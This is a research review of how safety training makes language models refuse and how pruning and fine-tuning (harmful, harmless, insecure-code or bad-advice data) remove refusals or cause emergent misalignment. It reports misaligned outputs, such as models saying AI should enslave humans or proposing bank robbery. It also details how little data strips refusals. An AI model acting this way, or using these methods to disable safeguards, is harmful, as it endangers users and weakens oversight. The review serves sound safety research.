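Neurologists call it a double dissociation when damage to one part of the brain impairs ability A but not B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A. Orgad and colleagues looked for the same pattern by separately pruning the weights for refusal and the weights for harmful generation. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The harmfulness scores in the first two rows come from replies that began with harmful text, since the model would otherwise refuse. The ranges in the last row cover two ways of choosing the refusal weights.

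| Version of the model | Refusal rate | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85% | 0.55 |
| Pruned for harmful generation | 99% | 0.04 |
| Pruned for refusal | 6–11% | 0.73–0.78 |

Each kind of pruning impaired its target and left the other ability working. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same pattern. The sets of weights for refusing, producing, explaining and detecting harm also barely overlapped. Any two sets shared no more than about 3% of their combined weights.

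The models mostly retained their understanding of harm after they lost the ability to generate harmful content, though with some damage. The Llama model's explanations of why requests are harmful fell in quality from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. It still classified harmful requests as harmful, but it misclassified 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%. Removing refusal could also impair understanding. After especially heavy pruning of its refusal weights, the Qwen model generated the explanation that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

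Refusal also occupies a smaller part of the network than harmful generation does. Pruning the refusal weights in only five to seven adjacent layers (11% to 16% of the total) had the same effect as pruning them throughout the model. No comparably narrow range of layers worked for harmful generation. Orgad and colleagues therefore describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that remain in place. This fits the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found, and how easily a compliant opening gets around a refusal.

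### When the separation appears during training

If safety training creates this separation, the separation should be weak in base models and grow during post-training. Orgad and colleagues tested this on checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of training. At each checkpoint, they pruned increasing numbers of weights and looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness they could get without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than 10 percentage points. A large reduction within that limit means that harmful generation depends on weights that contribute little to the model's other abilities.

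All the replies began with harmful text. For the post-trained checkpoints, the researchers also repeated the test with refusal disabled.

| Checkpoint | Reduction with refusal intact | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | not tested |
| After mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| After long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
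| After direct preference optimization (DPO) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Most of the substantial separation seen after supervised fine-tuning disappeared when the model could not refuse, because pruning at that stage had mainly made it refuse more. From DPO onward, pruning also impaired the model's ability to write harmful text when it could not refuse. Reinforcement learning added little, which makes sense because it did not train refusal further.

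A loss of 10 points is large for models that answered only about 43% to 45% of the trivia questions correctly. The jump at DPO also appears with a limit of 5 points, where the reductions with refusal disabled were 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%. Orgad and colleagues propose that training first installs the refusal gate and then reorganizes harmful generation behind it. The jump may occur at DPO because DPO uses complete harmful replies, but their experiment does not test that.

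They caution that the effects of alignment are hard to separate from those of extra training, because each checkpoint has had more training of all kinds than the one before it. The change may come from DPO itself or from something else about that stage. A proper test would give two copies of the same checkpoint equal amounts of preference training, one on safety and the other on harmless subjects.

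Comparisons with other models suggest that safety training produces the separation, but they are not conclusive. Mistral-7B-Instruct learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and with refusal disabled the reduction was only 39.7%. The Qwen2.5 base models, however, showed reductions above 95% with refusal intact. They already refuse fairly often, so Orgad and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data contained examples of safe behavior. Among the Qwen2.5 assistants, the separation also varied with size. It was absent at 1.5 billion parameters and clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

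### Whether reorganization is a change of values

Safety training can be shallow, mostly affecting the first tokens of a reply, and still reorganize a model internally. Both appear to be true of Llama-3.1-8B. Bach and colleagues found that the assistant version's divergence from its base model drops sharply after the opening of a reply. When Orgad and colleagues pruned both versions under the 10-point limit, harmfulness fell by 94.9% in the assistant but only 57.2% in the base model.

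The trained model treats malware and hate speech as related, which looks more like a general concept of harm than a list of forbidden topics. It also continues to represent harm after its output has stopped showing any sign of it. These findings don't necessarily mean that training changed the model's values.

But separating an ability from the rest of the model doesn't necessarily make the model averse to using it. A safety-trained model can still write harmful text fluently once refusal fails. Orgad and colleagues' pruning, not the original safety training, disabled the weights that support this ability. Even after pruning, fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of it, which suggests that the underlying knowledge remained.

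Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from a Llama-3 model barely changed its answers to harmless instructions. This is also some evidence against a change of values, because if refusals came from a general concern about harm, one might expect removing it to affect other behavior as well. The evidence is weak, though, since such a concern would have little effect on how a model answers a request for five foods native to Mexico.

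These experiments show that models represent harm in a fairly general way and that safety training connects this representation to refusal. This is only part of what a value requires, if a value is a disposition to avoid harm that guides behavior in many situations and persists under pressure. Finding a refusal direction or mapping the important weights cannot show whether the connection lasts when someone trains the model on new data.

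## How later fine-tuning removes refusals

Fine-tuning can break the connection between recognizing harm and refusing, even when nobody intends it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that common harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals. Harmful data have a larger effect, even with only a few adversarially designed examples.

Newer models are not clearly better. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two assistants on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers, and measured harmful compliance on HEx-PHI. They did the same with versions first trained on 256 or 10,000 extra safety examples. The table gives harmful-compliance rates after full fine-tuning and after LoRA.

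| Model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| with 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| with 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
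| with 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

The full fine-tuning was fairly aggressive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing earns 25%, the standard Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. General damage can't fully explain the rise in compliance, though, because Qwen's compliance rose by 56 points after 100 examples while its MMLU score fell by fewer than 5. Guo and colleagues tested only mid-size open-weight models and leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

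### The first six steps of harmful fine-tuning

In their 2024 study of shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues tracked this process token by token. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using up to 64 examples per step. The rate at which the model complied with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

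"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" measures the loss at each position t in the training answers, −log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), and the size of its gradient. Both were much larger at the first few tokens than later. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original, measured on the fine-tuned model's replies to HEx-PHI requests, was also largest at the start of the reply.

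We would expect this if safety training had mostly changed the opening of replies, because training affects improbable tokens most. In the earlier invented example of shallow training, raising the probability of a compliant first token from 0.001 to 0.8 raises the probability of the whole harmful reply to 0.4, even if the probability of the rest of the reply stays at 0.5.

### Harmless data and oversized steps

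Qi and colleagues also found large early gradients with harmless data, and nearly all of the rise in compliance came in the first ten steps. Llama-2's compliance rate was 22.1% after ten steps on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, and 25.5% after more than 600. On a set of database queries, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end of training.

They suggest that the cause is a habit unrelated to safety. Assistants learn to open ordinary replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in these datasets start directly. The model assigns such high probability to its usual opening that the mismatch produces very large updates, which may also affect the opening words of refusals.

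One of their control experiments supports this more strongly than the gradients do. They repeated the runs with a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and increases over the first ten steps. The warm-up reduced compliance after training on dialogue summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the model learned the task just as well. For database queries, compliance fell from 15.4% to 3.3%. Gemma, which they trained at a quarter of Llama-2's learning rate, never exceeded 2.9% on harmless data. Much of the fragility in these runs therefore came from how the fine-tuning started. The warm-up did not help when the training examples were harmful, and compliance still reached 89.4%.

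### Protecting the first five tokens

If refusals disappear through changes to the opening tokens, holding those tokens in place should preserve them. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing the training loss. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the example reply for as long as training continues. Their constrained loss reduces the push on a token once its probability has risen well above its value in the original model, and it does so more strongly at the opening:

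minimize Σₜ −(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]).

Here π_aligned is the original safety-trained model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. The gradient for each token equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight

wₜ = 2 / (1 + Rₜ^βₜ),

where Rₜ is the ratio inside the logarithm. At the start of training Rₜ is 1, so the weight is 1 and the constraint has no effect. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times more probable than in the original model, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that.

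The next table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The middle column shows compliance after training on the 100 harmful examples, and the right column shows accuracy after a separate training run on GSM8k, a set of school math problems.

| Training loss | Harmful-compliance rate | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Constrained, mainly on tokens 1–5 | 4.6% | 37.4% |
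| β = 0.1 at every token | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 at every token | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 at every token | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Constraining the opening tokens kept compliance at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. A weak constraint at every position gave almost no protection, so the protection came from the opening tokens. A strong constraint at every position also protected refusals but ruined the model's performance in mathematics. Without the warm-up used in the constrained runs, compliance rose to 29.1%, because the first steps are ordinary fine-tuning until the ratio moves away from 1.

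This shows that, for these models and data, harmful fine-tuning raises compliance mainly by changing the first few tokens of the response. It doesn't show which weights are responsible, because a change to any of them could make a compliant opening more likely, and the constraint would oppose that change wherever it occurred. The constraint also left the later tokens nearly free to change, so the constrained model may have become better at writing harmful answers, even though it seldom starts them.

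Extending safety training to later tokens gave less protection. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the version of Llama-2 that they had trained to recover from harmful openings. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, its compliance rate was still high at 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. It did much better after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, with a rate of 2.1% compared with 23.4%. Adding the constraint and warm-up lowered its rate on the harmful examples to 5.2%, which was no better than the original model with the same protection.

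### Why harmless training affects refusals

A common proposal for why learning an unrelated task weakens refusals is gradient conflict, in which some harmless examples push the weights in directions that oppose safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three versions of Llama-3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Compliance still rose to between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. With a second selection method, it rose to between 61.8% and 70.6%. Conflict seems to worsen the loss of refusals in most cases, but not to be necessary for it.

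**Curved training paths.** *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a puzzle about high-dimensional spaces. If refusal depends on only a few directions among billions of weights, an unrelated update should miss nearly all of them. In a space of 8 billion dimensions, a random direction has, on average, about one part in 800 million of its squared length along any ten given dimensions.

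Damage to a model's safety behavior can be measured with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights. For a small weight change Δ, the average KL divergence between the original and changed models on safety prompts is about ½ ΔᵀFΔ. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small step does the most damage.

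Their explanation is that fine-tuning can start out at right angles to these directions and then curve into them. Consider a model with just two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Refusal depends only on b, and moving b costs ½λb². Let the fine-tuning loss be −a − cab. At the start its gradient involves only a, so training seems safe. But as a grows, the loss begins to reward a larger b as well:

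1. After a short time t, a is about t.
2. The push on b is c times a, so b is about ct²/2.
3. The damage to refusal is therefore about λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. The constant c corresponds to the curvature coupling γ, which measures how strongly the fine-tuning path bends toward the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind, assuming that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, that the initial gradient has almost no overlap with them and that γ is not negligible. The proof also requires smooth functions, a short training time and infinitely small steps. Its simplest form also assumes that the starting model is already optimal on the safety task. If the initial gradient has a small overlap ε with the sensitive directions, the bound becomes informative only after about t = 2ε/γ.

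The experiments test part of this. In Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, sensitivity was indeed concentrated in a few directions. Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from compressed versions of each weight change and of F. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the more damaging datasets from the safer ones, with one exception. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to damage. The score requires the weight change, which is known only after training, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to predict damage in advance. They did not measure γ, which they think would take too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

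This account also has trouble explaining the warm-up experiments, in which making the early steps smaller removed nearly all the damage from fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data. The theory assumes infinitely small steps, so it can't account for an effect of step size. Overshooting is a simpler explanation for those runs.

**Disrupted routing.** Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves a model's representation of harm intact but disrupts its connection to refusal near the output. They mainly measure sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of a version of F for each block of weights, computed from the gradients of refusals to 100 harmful prompts. Safety training lowered sharpness by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness rose 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's weight matrices. The corresponding rise in a comparison model trained on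 science questions was 1.2-fold.

This seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' premise that safety training leaves the model in a region of sharp curvature. However, sharpness as Guo and colleagues measure it depends partly on how likely the model is to refuse. When a refusal's opening word has a probability of 0.99, the derivative for that word is 0.01. If the probability drops to 0.5, the derivative is 50 times larger, and its contribution to sharpness is 2,500 times larger. Gaining and losing refusals could therefore explain why sharpness is lower after safety training and higher after fine-tuning. It would not as easily explain why the increase is concentrated in the last layers.

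Guo and colleagues converted each layer's activations into token scores, as though that layer were the last. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose higher. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had not erased the refusal signal.

They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal over compliance. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change. But the model computes its first token directly from those activations, so copying them would restore most of the preference no matter where in the network the change had occurred.

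The last piece of evidence is that refusals return easily. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting replies with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced compliance, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models retain what safety training taught them. The inference is weak, because base models also complete a refusal when the start is written for them.

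**A pull back toward pretraining.** Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute fragility to the small size of safety datasets relative to pretraining data. They treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Their central quantity is the normalized compression rate, which puts a model's compression of different datasets on a common scale. They ask how much it changes for the pretraining data and for the safety data when a small third dataset is added. Under their assumptions, the change is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

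|D_pretraining| × change for pretraining ≈ |D_safety| × change for safety.

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the change is about 10,000 times greater for the safety data. Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The derivation assumes that the datasets are distinct and that their probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name the second assumption as their main theoretical limitation. The theorem also describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, which may be a more serious limitation. In practice, models are trained on one dataset after another, and the latest data usually have a disproportionately large influence.

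In their first test, they saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' replies and later checkpoints on earlier ones' replies. Training loss was lower in the second direction in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by as little as 0.0002. This is consistent with a pull toward the original model, but the earlier checkpoints' replies may simply have been easier to predict.

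In the second test, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training lost their safety faster, then levelled off. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews, so the effect is not specific to safety. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. However, training on unsafe replies itself makes a model more likely to give them, so these results do not establish that the model is returning to its pretrained behavior.

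Guo and colleagues did not find the same pattern with harmless data. In both model families, and on both Alpaca and a second instruction dataset, the version with 10,000 extra safety examples ended up complying less often than the one with 256.

If fine-tuning does return models to their pretrained behavior, cleaning the pretraining data should help. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 135-million-parameter models from scratch in a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. The models could learn what a drug does but had to refuse requests for a drug that would cause a particular harm. When every text that answered such requests was removed, the models still complied with 43.2% of these requests after harmless fine-tuning, because they could work out the answers by reversing what they had read about side effects. Removing all mention of harmful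 effects brought compliance close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Inserting short safety judgments throughout the training text lowered compliance to 2.2%, with an accuracy of 75.0%. In this setting, the pretrained behavior that models return to includes abilities that no single pretraining text contained.

None of these accounts has decisive support, and they are partly compatible. A curved path or an oversized early step could disrupt the routing, and the small amount of safety data could explain why so little training is needed to remove refusals. The findings with the best direct evidence are that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning and that the opening tokens are important, and both fit the routing account.

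### Losing refusals and gaining a harmful aim

Every compliance rate in these fine-tuning studies measures responses to harmful requests. A high rate shows that a model has stopped refusing, but it could do so without any tendency to cause harm. A helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request without being trained to refuse, would also score high. When the fine-tuning data is harmless, the model is much more likely to have lost the habit of refusing than to have gained a harmful aim, because summaries and database queries contain nothing that could teach it one. The 100 harmful examples are ambiguous because the user in each one asks for something harmful and gets it, so a model could learn obedience from them as easily as malice.

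Springer and colleagues' seven datasets included bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which other researchers have used to produce emergent misalignment. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, LLaMA-3.2-3B's score rose from 1.11 to 3.65 after full fine-tuning on the medical data and to 3.82 on the financial data. Because all 520 test prompts were harmful requests, these scores could reflect either a model that now complies with any request or one that tends to harm people. Telling the two apart requires prompts that ask for nothing harmful, so that any harm in the reply comes from the model.

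## How narrow fine-tuning changes behavior in unrelated domains

The insecure-code experiment used prompts of that kind. Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues released it in February 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they found the effect by accident while studying whether fine-tuned models can describe their own new tendencies. A model trained to write insecure code rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, but when they then tried harmless questions, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans.

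### The insecure-code experiment and its controls

The training data were 6,000 requests for programming help, such as writing a function that copies a file, each paired with a reply whose code contained a security vulnerability. The users did not ask for insecure code, and nothing in the data labeled it as insecure. The data also did not mention people, politics or AI.

The test questions were open-ended and unrelated to code, such as what the model would wish for, how to make a quick buck, or what to do when bored. After the training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Some other models also showed the effect, at varying rates.

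The number of unique examples mattered. Models trained on only 500 showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Removing refusals takes less data, at least in smaller models. Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama-2's refusals with only 100 harmful examples.

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with two controls.

| Training data | User's request | Reply | Misalignment on unrelated questions |
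|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary programming task | Vulnerable code, no warning | 20% on selected questions (GPT-4o) |
| Secure code | The same tasks | Secure code | None found |
| Educational | Vulnerable code for a stated legitimate purpose | The same vulnerable code | None found |

The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on thousands of programming examples does not by itself make a model malicious. If the cause were the narrowness of the data, or the loss of conversational habits from training on so much code, secure code should have had a similar effect.

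The educational control shows that vulnerable code alone isn't enough to cause the broad change in behavior. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the reply without implying malice. But the request probably also makes vulnerable code more likely under the model before fine-tuning, and likely tokens produce smaller updates. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of implied intent from the effect of update size.

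A later test weakened the conclusion from the second control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and asked it eight of the original questions. Its misalignment rate was near zero, as before. They then put each question inside a message that was about preparing class materials and said the answer contained no intentional errors. The rate rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message. The paper uses the term "conditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. In GPT-4o the effect was slight, at 0.3%. For GPT-4.1, then, the stated educational purpose had mostly restricted where the misalignment appeared rather than preventing it.

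### Bad advice and a single-number reward

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether the effect was limited to code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one field and one kind of answer at a time.

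The models answered 44 prompts, graded by a stricter standard than the original study's. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any of the fields produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

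The wrong-advice datasets all had effects of similar size, and these were larger than the effect of insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, but this may be partly due to the scoring. The obviously wrong data were often cartoonish, and models trained on them gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent.

A model that had been told to give bad answers wrote all of the replies in these datasets, so the text may carry traces of that instruction beyond the errors themselves. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained on number sequences from a misaligned model became misaligned too, even though the sequences had no visible connection to misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice might similarly copy a broad disposition from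 the model that wrote it, which would be a less interesting explanation for the change in behavior.

Reinforcement learning removes that route, because the model being trained writes its own replies. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini on insecure code and on health, legal and car-maintenance advice. A grader rewarded inaccurate replies in some runs and accurate ones in others. Each reply received a single number as its reward, whereas a written example specifies every token, perhaps several hundred in all. Rewarding inaccurate replies still caused significant misalignment in many of the fields, and caused more in a helpful-only version of the model. The models also became less coherent during training, so Wang and colleagues used the last checkpoint at which less than 5% of answers were incoherent.

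Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The reward is a single number, which can't describe an ideology or a list of crimes, so the detail in the misaligned answers must come from the model. But the reward could have favored malice indirectly. If some of o3-mini's wrong replies were also malicious, they earned the same reward as honest-sounding mistakes, and training made them more likely too. This would fit the stronger effect in the helpful-only model, which probably produced such replies more often. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own replies.

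### Why a local update can act elsewhere

A model uses many of the same weights for unrelated tasks, such as writing a Python function and answering a question about boredom, so fine-tuning it on one task can change how it does the other. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, works out when this must happen.

Take a toy model with three weights, all starting at zero. Weight *a* acts on every prompt, *b* only on coding prompts and *c* only on requests for advice. The model's output is a score for how strongly it tends toward a bad reply:

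coding score = a + b, advice score = a + c.

The gradient of the coding score with respect to (a, b, c) is (1, 1, 0), and that of the advice score is (1, 0, 1), so both scores depend on a. Suppose we fine-tune only on coding until the coding score reaches 1. Gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), which also raises the advice score to 0.5.

The weights (0, 1, 0) would have fitted the coding example equally well without changing the model's advice. Gradient descent doesn't reach them because the coding example doesn't distinguish *a* from *b*. Reaching them would also take a longer step, of length 1 instead of about 0.71. If the gradients for the two prompts didn't overlap, fitting one prompt would leave the model's output on the other unchanged.

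In the general version of this argument, let r be the list of gaps between the model's outputs and the targets on the training examples. Let σ be the most that a step of length 1 in the weights can change those outputs.

1. Gradient descent moves the weights only along combinations of the training examples' gradients. These combinations form the fine-tuning tangent space.
2. Closing the gaps takes a step of length at least ‖r‖/σ.
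3. Now consider every step of length 1 inside the tangent space, and how much each changes the outputs on some other set of prompts. Let γ² be the smallest average squared change that any of them causes. Awasthi and colleagues call γ the tangent-space overlap.
4. The average squared change on the other prompts is therefore at least γ²‖r‖²/σ².

In the toy model, γ² is 0.5, r is 1 and σ² is 2. The bound is 0.25, which equals the square of the change in the advice score.

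This derivation holds for a linear model. In a neural network, the gradients change direction as the weights change. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, still holds as long as fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance and the gradients change smoothly.

Keeping the weight change small therefore offers limited protection against spillover. In the toy model, halving the step length halves both the spillover and the intended change. In tests on a small network with one attention layer, Awasthi and colleagues added a penalty that kept the weights near their starting values. The weights moved much less, but spillover was still large when the overlap was large.

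They also tested whether prompts far from the training data are safer. Their inputs were lists of 80 random numbers, and they made the second group more distant by multiplying its variance by up to 80. Spillover grew with distance. This is limited evidence about distance itself, because larger inputs also make the outputs more sensitive to any change in the weights. In the linear model, multiplying the variance by 80 multiplies the squared change in the output by 80. The result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' finding that language models gave worse replies to prompts nearer the training data. Li and colleagues measured distance in the model's internal representation, and in any one layer two prompts with similar activations tend to have overlapping gradients.

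A larger obstacle to applying the bound to emergent misalignment is that it assumes a squared-error loss, which language models do not normally use. A more serious one is that γ depends on the least harmful direction in the tangent space. If one combination of the training gradients has no effect on the other prompts, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Each new example can add directions, so the bound weakens as the dataset grows, and 6,000 examples with many tokens each would add many more. Awasthi and colleagues present the account as plausible for emergent misalignment but say it still needs testing in real language models.

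*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests, in a language model, the narrower idea that breadth is a by-product of optimization, which arises when the gradient for the narrow task happens to lie along directions that govern other behavior. The researchers identified a small set of internal directions linked to misalignment. Removing these from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, but removing them from the weight gradients left it almost unchanged at 26.6%. If breadth were such a by-product, both interventions should have lowered misalignment. However, the overlap in the bound involves all the weights together, and a model can probably produce the same activations by changing other weights, so the result doesn't rule out overlap in general.

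### Tokens that every conversation shares

The toy model leaves open what *a* stands for in a real assistant. One possibility, from the 2026 piggyback hypothesis, is the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, which are the same in every conversation. Fine-tuning on insecure code could attach the new behavior partly to these tokens, which would then carry it into conversations on any topic.

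This is somewhat plausible, since refusals also depend partly on these tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that training prompts and unrelated test prompts shifted in moderately to highly similar ways. When they measured at the last token of the prompt, which in chat models is usually a formatting token, the similarity of the shifts was related to the overlap between the two sets of prompts. But by that point the model has combined information from the whole prompt, so a similar shift there does not necessarily come from the token itself.

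Including harmless conversations in the training data should make the behavior depend less on the formatting tokens, which both kinds of conversation contain, and more on whatever is specific to the bad examples. In the toy model, adding *n* harmless topics, each with its own weight and a target score of zero, lowers the shared weight *a* from 0.5 to 1/(n + 2), and the coding weight *b* rises to make up the difference. With eight harmless topics, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9, so a topic that was not in the training data scores only 0.1, while coding still scores 1.

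Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the mix was 90% insecure code, nearly all of the misalignment was confined to prompts that resembled the code. GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions was below 0.4%, but it rose to 25.0% when the model was told to format its answer as a Python string. GPT-4.1's rate rose from at most 2.1% to 43.3%.

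The blog post *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* describes a smaller test that gave models more obvious hints that they were in a specific domain while training them on bad medical advice. Broad misalignment fell without the need for harmless conversations, but the models still gave bad medical advice.

Both results fit the piggyback hypothesis, but the shared element could also be something other than formatting, such as the assistant's usual tone or the general situation of answering a question. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) suggests a more general version of the idea, in which training rewards malicious behavior on code while nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. This explains the mixing results without giving any particular tokens a special role. Testing whether the formatting tokens are responsible would require changing or removing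 them while keeping the question and the kind of reply the same.

### Spread to similar tasks

A behavior attached only to tokens that all conversations share should appear about equally often everywhere, but emergent misalignment is uneven. The data-mediated transfer account, named in the ICML version of Askin and colleagues' study, is an attempt to explain this by the structure of the data.

The study separates a prompt's domain (its topic) from its task (what the model has to do). Its dataset combines three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 training prompts with aligned and misaligned replies, and 400 test prompts. The researchers fine-tuned models on the misaligned replies from one combination and tested them on all 12. They also used 240 prompts from 29 other domains.

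In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, misalignment spread readily from one domain to another, and its rate varied more by task than by domain. The rate was usually highest when the test task matched the training task. For example, when tutoring in other subjects, a model trained on misaligned tutoring misbehaved more than one trained on misaligned critique. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because replies in both can tell the user what to do.

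Misalignment rates may differ between tasks partly because some tasks leave more room for harmful replies. An open question about a risky investment allows a coherent but harmful answer, whereas a summary of a mathematical passage is more likely to be wrong or incoherent than harmful. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for coherent but harmful answers, without showing it any replies. Fine-tuned models tended to give misaligned replies more often to prompts with higher ratings.

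Another of their experiments shows that topic can still matter. They trained a Qwen3-14B student model to imitate the next-token probabilities of a copy that was misaligned on medical tutoring. The student gave misaligned replies to 65.2% of prompts on medical tutoring, 45.2% on finance tutoring (same task, different topic), 74.8% on medical advice (same topic, different task) and 25.8% on sports summaries (both different). Changing only the topic reduced misalignment, but changing only the task did not, presumably because advice is so close to tutoring and leaves more room for harm. The finding that task matters more than topic therefore depends on which tasks are compared.

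To control similarity directly, Askin and colleagues built an artificial language. Each domain is a network of possible transitions between hidden steps, and each prompt is a sequence drawn from that network. The task determines which steps the model must repeat in its answer. Every task has two valid answers, such as the last step or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily labeled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They trained a small model from scratch on both answers, fine-tuned it to give the aligned answer in every domain and task, and then fine-tuned it on the misaligned answer in a single domain and task.

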